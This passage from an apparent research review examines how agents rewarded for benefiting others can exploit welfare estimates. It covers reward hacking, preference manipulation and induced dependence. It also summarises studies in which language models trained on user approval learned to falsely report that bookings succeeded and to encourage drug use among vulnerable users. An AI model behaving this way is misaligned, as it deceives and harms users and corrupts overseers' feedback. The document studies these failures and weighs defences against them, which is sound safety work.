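These estimates can enter K's learning in two places. In *self-referenced reward*, K feeds them into an ordinary social preference and adds the result to its own reward. In *self-referenced advantage*, K's reward stays the same and the estimates change how K updates its policy. The learning algorithm normally makes an action more likely if things then went better than K's critic expected. Self-referenced advantage adds a similar score for J:

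J's score = estimated reward + γ × V_K(J's next observation) − V_K(J's observation)

plus the same quantity for later steps, with decreasing weights. An action of K's becomes more likely if J tends to do better than expected after it. J's luck adds noise but cancels out on average, because it doesn't depend on what K did.

### What self-referenced agents learned

Mohamed and colleagues tested three social preferences: inequity aversion, a form of social value orientation, and a purely benevolent preference that adds a share of the others' average outcome. They call the last one "empathetic influence", though it contains no measure of influence. They chose settings using two or three random seeds, then trained each chosen version on eight new seeds.

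In *Escape Room*, each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10, so the best possible total is 20 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents earned about 0. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 both with the true rewards and with self-referenced rewards plus the look-ahead. Benevolent agents averaged 15.7 with self-referenced advantage. With self-referenced reward and no look-ahead, they earned nothing, because they had never been through the door and so couldn't recognise that another agent had gained by reaching it.

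In the groups that escaped, the same agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and discounted an agent's gains if it had been ahead. In one such group, the agents shared the job and even the worst-off gained 1.27 per episode, but the group's total fell to about 13 because the agents failed to coordinate turns.

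The table gives average results for Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven.

| Preference | Source of the others' rewards | Cleanup total | Cleanup poorest | Harvest total | Harvest poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Benevolent | Estimates, in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
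| Inequity-averse | True rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse | Estimates, in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

The large negative totals come from agents firing penalty beams at one another, and they varied enormously between runs.

The benevolent agents with true rewards harvested 1,530 apples in Cleanup while their poorest member got none. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. The reward information was exact, so a better estimate wouldn't have helped. These agents valued the average of the others' rewards, and the average was high. If J had been one of the cleaners, K would have scored well even though J got no apples.

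Inequity-averse agents with self-referenced rewards and the look-ahead shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also did better than inequity-averse agents with the true rewards, which is surprising, since estimated rewards shouldn't be more useful than true ones. The likely reason is that the agents with true rewards didn't have the look-ahead. It doubled the total for the self-referenced agents, so without it they would have earned less than the 964 in the table.

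The method did worst in Harvest, where the reward model relied on image features learned for another purpose and the 50-point beam penalty dominated what it learned. The Harvest results are also hard to interpret as evidence of concern for others, because the poorest member of a control group whose agents ignored one another and only rescaled their own rewards ended with 31, more than the poorest member of any group in the table.

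### Seeing only part of the map

When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window around itself, the inequity-averse agents with self-referenced rewards and the look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup. Their reward estimates still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99. Mohamed and colleagues traced the failure to the look-ahead by switching it on and off.

| Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, partial view | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
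|---|---|---|
| Self-referenced rewards | 111 apples | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 apples | 0 |

K's critic had to estimate how well J would do from a view of part of the map that K might never have seen from that position. Its estimates were often wrong, and inequity-averse agents reacted to inequities that didn't exist. Benevolent agents using self-referenced advantage still collected about 1,280 apples, as many as with the full view, because errors in the policy update mostly added noise.

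This result is worrying for benefit conditions because they need an estimate of J's value. K couldn't produce one, though it accurately estimated what J had just received. The method also still gives K the observations J makes from its own position, and rival car makers might be no more willing to share their camera feeds than their objectives.

### When K and J want different things

In another test, two of the five Cleanup agents received 2 points per apple and the others received 1. A self-referenced agent values everyone's apples at its own rate, so it couldn't account for this difference. Groups of self-referenced agents still divided their rewards more evenly than groups that used the true rewards. The poorest agent got 101 instead of 1 under the benevolent preference, and 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion.

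However, no group took account of the different values. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and received about twice the reward, even in groups that could see the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore can't show whether self-reference would mislead agents that do respond to such differences.

The test was also mild because every agent still liked apples, so an agent that misjudged how much another liked them would get only the size of the benefit wrong. An agent that misjudges what another likes can mistake harm for benefit. Suppose in the Left/Right example that Left has berries worth 10 to J and nothing to K, and Right has mushrooms worth 10 to K and nothing to J. When K signals "Right", J goes there with probability 0.9. Using its reward model, K estimates J's expected payoff at 9, up from 5 without the signal. K therefore gets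 credit for a gain of 4, although J's expected payoff has actually fallen by 4.

### Inferring J's preferences from its behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids this mistake by inferring a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. J's habit of going to the berries would then count as evidence that it likes them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two basic difficulties. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the inference depends on a never entirely accurate assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour.

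A common assumption is that J chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(η × J's action value)

where η measures how reliably J picks the better action. If J goes Left 90% of the time, then

η × (J's action value for Left − J's action value for Right) = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2

With η = 1, Left is better by 2.2, and with η = 0.22 it is better by 10. If J tends to pick the worse option, η is negative and J prefers Right. An observer could try to learn J's preferences and reliability together, but Skalse and Abate cite results by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that bad explanations always remain possible, even if the observer favours simple ones.

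The equation also contains only the difference in value between actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that raising the value of every action in a situation by the same amount doesn't change behaviour. So we can tell from J's choices inside the box which actions it prefers there, but not how much it minds being there.

Watching J walk in and out doesn't settle the matter. Suppose J avoids the box, and an observer's estimate of J's value inside is 100 too high. With γ = 0.99, the observer can still explain J's behaviour by assuming an extra penalty of 99 for walking in. If K then pushes J into the box, J seems to gain the 100 without the penalty, so K seems to have helped J. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a potential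 of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described.

For the same reason, J's behaviour is more useful for estimating the benefit of advice than of gifts. The earlier formula for benefit through J's choices multiplies J's action values by changes in its action probabilities. Those changes add up to zero, so an unknown constant in the action values cancels out. But if K gives J an apple or locks J up, the training process needs that constant to estimate the effect on J.

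More varied observations can help. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), watching an agent in two sufficiently different groups can reveal its rewards up to a single constant, provided the observer knows how altruistic it is. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader that commits to a strategy and a follower that responds, much like K and J. A ranger patrol, for example, must predict how poachers will respond. They prove that in some games, even unlimited data on the follower's responses to one fixed strategy isn't enough for the leader to choose well. If the leader varies its strategy in informative ways, its expected shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of interactions.

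K may need to experiment on J to learn what J wants, and some of those experiments could harm J. The guarantee is also about the leader's own payoff. Rangers want to know what poachers value so they can stop the poachers from getting it.

### When K has shaped J's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning treats J's behaviour as evidence of J's preferences, whereas an influence reward pays K for making J's behaviour depend on K. Ward showed what happens in the extreme case. The theorem in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* has two conditions:

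- K can make a J with any preferences behave in any way.
- K doesn't care which kind of J ends up behaving in which way.

An observer then learns nothing about J's preferences from J's behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour K assigned to J, and K's assignment doesn't depend on what J wants, so the observer would have seen the same behaviour if J had wanted something else.

Few real influencers have this much control. If some kinds of J are easier to push towards certain behaviour, and the observer knows which, the observer can still learn something about J from its behaviour. But Ward also notes that the problem arises even when K doesn't manipulate J, as long as the observer can't tell whether K did.

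If K controls J's moves only part of the time, they are still evidence of what J prefers, but weaker evidence than if J had acted alone. Suppose an observer thinks J is equally likely to prefer Left or Right, and J left alone takes its preferred side 90% of the time. Seeing J go Left then makes the observer 90% confident that J prefers Left. If K decides J's move by a coin toss half the time, the observer's confidence should be only 70%. If K always decides this way, the observer's confidence should stay at 50%.

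An observer that ignores K's role can infer the opposite of what J prefers. In the original Left/Right example, where only Left is rewarded, J goes Right 82% of the time if K signals "Right" nine times in ten and J usually follows the signal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would indicate that J prefers Right, and a benefit condition based on this estimate would reward K for sending J there. This can happen even if K isn't trying to distort the estimate.

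If the training process learned J's preferences from its behaviour while K is silent, J would seem indifferent in that example, because it hasn't yet discovered that choosing Left brings a reward and picks each side half the time without a signal. A benefit condition is most useful when J is inexperienced, misinformed or under pressure, and in those cases J's behaviour is a poor guide to what is good for it.

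### Asking J

J could instead report how well it is doing, or say which of two outcomes it prefers. Reports can reveal preferences that behaviour doesn't. For example, J might never get to choose between starting an episode free and starting it in the box, but it can still say which it would prefer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with different kinds of data, including comparisons between whole sequences of events, and notes that combining sources may reduce this ambiguity.

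Comparisons alone show only how J ranks the outcomes. To measure how much worse the box is, the training process could ask J about gambles. If J is indifferent between a certain modest harvest and a gamble with equal chances of a large harvest and the box, the modest harvest lies halfway between the other two on J's own scale.

This assumes that J understands the question, knows the answer and has no reason to lie. A simple apple-collecting agent can't answer unless its designer builds in a way to report, and the report is then only as accurate as J's own critic. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) note in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* that people's goals can be hard to express fully, ambiguous or contradictory.

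K may also affect whether J reports anything. In one version of Ward's vaccine game, an assistant can poison the human on the other team so that the human gives no feedback. If the training process took silence to mean that the human had no complaint, the poisoning would look harmless.

### Counting J's options

A designer who doesn't know what J wants could reward K for increasing what J can do. The usual measure is empowerment, the information that J's actions can carry about its future states.

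Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with

assistant's reward = task reward + c × the user's empowerment

where c is a weight. In one test, four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. The comparison was with assistants that guessed the person's goal from a list. The step counts cover only successful attempts.

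| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses from two goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the list was short and correct. When inference failed, the assistant had often put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, giving the assistant no further evidence of where they wanted to go.

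Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a program. The people landed successfully 33% of the time when the program's reward included a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. But if the weight on empowerment was too high, the program kept the craft hovering, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and landing removes those options.

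Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a measure that an agent could learn by watching, without access to a simulator. They proposed three versions of what they call *choice*:

- *Discrete choice*: the number of states J can reach within n steps.
- *Entropic choice*: the entropy of J's state after n steps, which measures how spread out the possibilities are and takes account of their probabilities.
- *Immediate choice*: the entropy of J's next action.

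In a foraging game where two agents had to cooperate to pick apples, a helper rewarded only for J's immediate choice helped J about as much as one that received J's reward. In a game of tag, helpers rewarded for J's immediate choice protected J better than helpers that received J's reward, perhaps because they got feedback at every step and not just when J was caught. J had finished learning in both games, and the researchers calculated its immediate choice directly from its policy, so they didn't test how well a helper could estimate that choice by watching J.

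They also found that when an apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. It did this because J would have had fewer options inside the corridor, even though the apple was the only thing J wanted. Looking further ahead fixed the problem in this game.

Immediate choice also conflicts with the influence reward. In the Left/Right example, J's immediate choice is 0.693 nats without a signal and 0.325 after either signal. The difference, 0.368, equals K's influence reward. In general, K's average influence reward equals the average amount by which its actions reduce J's immediate choice. A bonus for immediate choice would therefore discourage honest and misleading advice equally, because both make J more decided.

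### Options that J has no use for

Empowerment can count options that are worthless to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. One assistant lets the person flip any of seven useless switches but blocks every goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight possibilities, or 3 bits, so empowerment over the three steps is 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and makes all four goals reachable, but empowerment is then only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore let the person flip the switches and block the goals.

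Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting attainable goals instead. For each goal g that J might have, they calculate C(g), the discounted probability that J would reach it if it tried, and define

J's power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of C(g)²

The square gives more weight to goals that J can reach reliably. If J is certain to reach whichever of the four goals it tries for, its power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the useless switches add nothing to this total.

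The two approaches often agree in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments of 50 states each and compared empowerment with a score that rises with the power measure. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They left useless options out of the simulation, so the agreement would probably be lower in a world that contains them.

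The power measure requires a list of J's possible goals and a model of how J would pursue each one, but not knowledge of which goal J has. If the list includes the goal of having a particular switch on, the switches become valuable again. Leaving such goals out is a judgement about what could matter to J, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Comparing one agent's gains with another's

Even a perfect account of J's preferences wouldn't show how J's gains compare with anyone else's. If a designer multiplies all of J's rewards by 10, J's best policy stays the same. A J that sometimes makes mistakes would also behave the same if η were ten times smaller. Bergerault and colleagues use this equivalence to rescale rewards freely. J's choices between gambles don't reveal the scale either, because multiplying every outcome by 10 leaves J's preferences between the gambles unchanged.

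The choice of reward units can reverse a decision. In the earlier bribery example, K gained 3, J gained 2 and the flooded bystander lost 10, for a total of −5. If the designer had recorded the bystander's rewards in units ten times larger, its loss would be 1 and the total would be +4. A rule that total welfare must not fall would then allow the bribe, even though the bystander's preferences are the same.

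Rules that need only the direction of each agent's change avoid the problem, because whether J gains or loses does not depend on the units. Such rules include gating the influence reward on whether J benefits and requiring that nobody end up worse off. Prosocial weights, inequity aversion and any bonus that trades J's gains against K's task reward all depend on the units.

The designer can choose a common scale, but any scale adds another assumption. Demir and colleagues set each agent's worst result at 0 and its best at 1, which treats the gap between them as equally important for everyone. One agent's choice between two flavours of apple then counts as much as another's choice between eating and starving. Heitzig and Potham's measure also runs from 0 to 1 for each goal. They point out that this prevents a "utility monster", an agent whose enormous rewards would outweigh everyone else's,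 but it also makes a trivial goal count as much as a vital one.

Self-reference uses K's scale for everyone. In Mohamed and colleagues' test, a self-referenced agent would regard two agents with 100 apples each as equally well off. If one agent's true reward were 2 per apple and the other's were 1, their true totals would be 200 and 100. Comparing the true totals is fairer if the higher number reflects greater need or enjoyment, but the difference could also be an arbitrary choice of units, and the agents' behaviour would not show which it was.

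## How a welfare estimate can itself be exploited

A welfare estimate can be wrong by accident, because of missing data or an arbitrary choice of units. Once K's bonus depends on the estimate, K's training also reinforces any behaviour that raises it, whether or not it helps J. A benefit condition may therefore stop K from misleading J about where the apples are, but give K a reason to distort the evidence about how J is doing.

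### When raising a proxy does harm

The estimate is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy is open to exploitation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, but true return of π′ < true return of π

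Training that moved from π to π′ would raise the proxy but lower the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that raising it can never lower the true return.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot is rewarded 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, a result the owner values less can't score higher, as long as the robot always cleans the same set of rooms.

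That second proxy also fails if the robot can randomise its actions. Cleaning only the attic every day scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen nine days in ten (1 against 0.9), but is worth less to the owner (1 against 1.8). Skalse and colleagues prove that when K can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two treats every policy as equally good. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

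Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any imperfect estimate of J's welfare allows some change in K's behaviour that looks better for J but is actually worse. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that change, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

### Four ways to raise the estimate without helping J

K can exploit errors in the critic's predictions of J's return. Suppose K has many ways of influencing J, each of which lowers J's return by 1 point, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are correct on average, at −1, but K learns to use the action with the highest estimate, which favors actions the critic overestimates. That highest estimate averages about +0.5 with 10 actions, +1.5 with 100, and +2.2 with 1,000, while J still loses 1 point every time. If the critic keeps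 learning from J's actual rewards, it will correct each overestimate once K has used that action often enough, but K can then switch to another overestimated action.

If K's reward depends on J's report of how well J is doing, K can inflate that report. Suppose K is 70% sure that going Left will give J 10 points, and J rates K's advice by the points it expects to get. If K tells J how sure it is, J rates the advice 7, but if K claims to be certain, J rates it 10. J goes Left either way and gets 7 points on average. K could also give J 1 point for reporting a gain of 8 that never happened, and J would have no reason to refuse.

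K may be able to change what J wants. In the box example, J's value is 2 inside and 10 outside. Suppose K loses 5 points if it opens the box, or 1 point if it gets J to like the box, after which J would value being inside at 9. If K's bonus equals the increase in J's value, as J judges it at each point, K nets 8 − 5 = 3 for opening the box and 7 − 1 = 6 for getting J to like it and leaving J inside. J's report would be sincere, and the critic's estimate could be accurate.

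K can also make J need its help. Suppose J finds 6 apples a day alone and 10 with K's directions. Compared with K doing nothing, K's help is worth 4 apples a day. If J gets out of practice and can find only 2 alone, K's help is worth 8, although J still eats 10. K earns more by creating the need it then meets, as it does when it locks J in the box and lets J out again. If the baseline were instead that K had done nothing from the start, J's unaided harvest would stay at 6, but the training process would have to estimate what J would have learned without K.

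### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this kind of dependence for an AI that can only give advice. The model tracks ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, which changes after every message:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the next value of ε is 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27. If the advisor keeps sending such messages, ε levels off at two thirds.

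An advisor that earns approval in each round can give up some approval early to build reliance that earns it more later. This raises its total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, with the same reward in both. A designer who tested the advisor only in short sessions would find nothing wrong.

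Checking each message for its effect on behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues would be zero for that message, but K could earn larger influence rewards later because J had become more compliant. The person's goals stay the same throughout, but the outcome they can guarantee regardless of the advisor's recommendations gets worse, assuming the advisor can recommend any action available to them.

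Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. There is some evidence that help can weaken people's ability to do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports both effects and argues that optimising AI systems for immediate helpfulness may erode the abilities of the people they assist.

### Language models that learn from approval

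No experiment has tested whether agents rewarded only for beneficial influence exploit the welfare estimate. The closest evidence comes from language models, where a user's approval often serves as the estimate of the user's welfare.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on its good and bad ratings before starting the next. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the settings.

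In one setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model poorly for mentioning it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

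This targeting is a problem for any benefit condition that uses an average. If 2% of users lose 10 points each and the other 98% gain 1, the average user gains 0.78.

Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model then stopped lying and relied on discouraging users from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training, even in the most harmful models.

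Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the results show what happens when a model is trained on exploitable ratings, but not how common such ratings are. But real people's ratings have similar weaknesses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

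In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could reduce people's autonomy. A conversation could do this by distorting people's beliefs, replacing their value judgements or taking over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

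They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were much lower when users had acted on the AI's words or moral judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values. But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false.

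These comparisons don't show that people prefer losing autonomy. The users chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. The low ratings also result partly from how the classifiers identified harm, since they often relied on the user's expressions of regret.

The language-model results apply only partly to agents like those in Cleanup. K can't flatter a J that has a fixed reward function, and if the training process counts J's apples directly, K has no report to inflate. K could still exploit a critic's errors, and it could make J dependent because J's policy keeps changing as J learns. The language-model results are more relevant when J is a person, or when J's reward comes from ratings or from a model that is still learning.

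### Whose preferences count when preferences change

If K can change what J wants, even a complete record of J's preferences over time isn't enough to determine whether K helped. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Leaving him alone scores 0, so the system scores higher by converting him.

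Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count. The table restates them with J as the person affected.

| Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| J's at each moment | K gains by making J easier to satisfy |
| J's at the end | K can disregard every objection J had earlier |
| J's at the start | K holds J to wishes that J may have outgrown |
| Those J would have had without K | K has no reason to help J develop better ones, and can still influence J in unwanted ways |
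| J's at each moment, with K forbidden to alter how they develop | K may be able to do almost nothing |
| J's now, with K ignoring the future | K is less capable, and some manipulation works at once |
| One set that the designer judges to be correct | The designer has to make that judgement, and K may still push J away from those preferences |
| All those J could come to have, with K doing at least as well as inaction by each | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

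Using J's initial preferences does not remove every reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues built these small cases to make the rules fail, so they can't tell us how often each rule would fail in practice, but they show that better measurement wouldn't be enough. If the system were giving Bob piano lessons, the same −100 and +100 could represent a beginner's frustration followed by enjoyment, and most people would approve of the change. A training process that uses only the numbers can't distinguish the two stories. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a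 theory of whose preferences should count.

If J's reward function never changes, J has the same preferences at the start, at each moment and at the end, so this disagreement disappears.

### When J is the one exploiting the estimate

J can also gain by misleading whoever estimates its welfare. Suppose K gives 3 apples a round to any agent that seems unable to pick its own, and J can pick 5. If J only has to claim to be helpless, it can pick its 5 and still receive the 3, for a total of 8. If K judges by what J does, J must leave its own 5 apples on the ground to receive 3, so it does better by being honest.

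Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, analyse this difference for a government that pays people to make greener choices. The government pays more to people who need more persuading, so someone who already likes cycling could profit by passing for a driver. Earlier work often assumed that such a person could simply declare a false profile. Araldo and colleagues assume that the government infers the profile from past choices, so the cyclist has to keep making choices that a driver would make. The advantage of pretending is then

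advantage = gain from larger payments − cost of acting against one's own preferences

They prove a limit on the gain, and from it a condition under which pretending can't pay in round t:

t < 1 + (2 / D) × (C / R)²

D is the most that a single choice can reveal about which profile the person is following, measured as a KL divergence. C is the least the person can lose by pretending for one round, and R is the difference in the person's expected benefit between the largest and smallest payments. If D is 0.02 and C is half of R, pretending can't leave the person better off before round 26, though it might after that.

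A smaller D extends the protection, because someone misrepresenting themselves needs longer to convince a government that finds it hard to tell people apart. But such a government will also personalise its payments less accurately.

Araldo and colleagues simulated the scheme using data on how people travel in London. The best payment for cycling was nothing for people inclined to cycle, £0.10 for those inclined to use public transport and £0.90 for those inclined to drive. Cyclists who were honest about their inclination did better than those who hid it when the government learned people's inclinations from their choices, but worse when it accepted what people declared.

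This is encouraging for estimates based on behaviour, but a major limitation is that the analysis assumes a pretender picks one false profile and sticks to it, ruling out more elaborate long-term planning. A J trained by reinforcement learning could learn to act helpless while K is forming its estimate and then collect the benefits. K would also have little reason to expose a J that exaggerated how much K's help was worth, because the exaggeration would increase K's own bonus.

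### Waiting for the outcome

One defence against inflated reports is to ask J later, when it knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. A customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can learn about the products only from the assistant. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after a language model had simulated the customer's decision and its outcome. Language models also supplied the ratings used in training.

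They then tried both versions on 200 people, who rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
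| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, although customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing. In simulation, the first assistant falsely claimed that products had the features customers wanted, whereas the one trained with hindsight admitted when no product had them.

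The designer now has to trust the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can be inaccurate without encouraging manipulation, because it predicts outcomes without seeing the assistant's sales talk. The assistant therefore has no incentive to deceive the simulator through the conversation. But if the simulator consistently overrates a product, the assistant can still learn to recommend it.

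Waiting to collect a rating also works best when the truth comes out quickly, as when a television arrives with the wrong resolution. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations. If K has changed what J wants, a later rating comes from the changed J, so using it applies the second rule in the table of preferences.

If J has a fixed reward function, the training process can wait and add up the rewards J actually received instead of using the critic's prediction. This removes the critic's error from one side of the comparison. The training process must still estimate the baseline or replay the game to get it, because the baseline describes something that didn't happen.

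### Requiring several estimates to agree

A designer could train several critics and give K credit only for the lowest of their estimates. Suppose again that an action lowers J's welfare by 1 point and each critic's error has a standard deviation of 1. One critic will rate the action as a gain 16% of the time. Five critics with independent errors will all do so about once in 10,000 times. If K has 100 such actions to choose from, a single critic will almost certainly rate at least one as a gain, but the chance that all five rate the same action as a gain is only about 1%.

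The drawback is that K loses credit for real help. If an action gains J 1 point, all five estimates will be positive only 42% of the time, so K will often do better by leaving J alone.

The calculation relies on the critics making different errors, because five critics with identical errors are no better than one. If they learn from the same data, and that data doesn't include what happens after an action that K rarely takes, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

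Agreement between critics also doesn't help when J's preferences can change, because every critic may correctly predict that J will be content in the box. The last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, applies the same caution to preferences by requiring K's policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences J could have. Under this rule, the system can't convert Bob, because he objects beforehand, but it also couldn't give him piano lessons if he rated them the same way. As with the worst-case reward for several agents, a single pessimistic set of preferences can block everything. The rule also doesn't protect J if the relevant set of preferences is missing.

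### Removing the incentive to change J

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way for K to pursue its goal without gaining from changes to a *delicate* part of the world. A part is delicate if a good outcome for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily cause a bad one. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

K's reward comes from a causal model of the environment. In the model, the delicate part develops as it would have after some default action, while K's action has its usual effects on everything else. Suppose J's preferences are the delicate part in the box example, and the default is doing nothing. The calculation then uses the preferences J would have had if K had done nothing, so K gets no bonus for getting J to like the box and loses 1 point. Opening the box still earns 8 − 5 = 3, so K opens it.

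K may still change J's preferences as a side effect, and has no reason to avoid doing so. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. J's skill at finding apples may not be stable. If the training process held that skill at its default level in its calculations, K would gain nothing by eroding it. But J would still lose the skill if the most convenient directions for K to give taught J nothing.

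The designer also has to decide which parts of J to protect. K can't influence J without changing something about J. Even an honest signal works by changing J's beliefs, so protecting all of them would remove K's reward for sharing useful information as well as for lying.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that proving stability is an open problem and that experiments alone generally can't reveal these separate effects beyond a single step. The designer has to trust a causal model and a default action instead of J's reports.

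Oberman considers two simpler barriers to dependence. The first is an outside limit on how much of a person's behaviour follows the advice, which also limits how much control the person can lose. The second is to reset the relationship often enough to remove the incentive to build reliance, as in the 15-round sessions. Neither undoes harm that has already happened, and measuring influence once, before deployment, doesn't help because influence grows with use. Resets also weaken cooperation that depends on repeated play, because J can't respond to K's past behaviour if it can't remember K.

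### Limiting how hard K optimises

When training raises an imperfect proxy, the true reward often improves at first and then collapses. Skalse and colleagues cite several cases of this, and leave open whether limited optimisation could make a hackable proxy safe. A designer could stop K's training before the collapse, but would need another measure of J's welfare to know when to stop. A reliable measure that takes too much work to use as a reward, such as a careful interview with J, can still be worth using for occasional checks.

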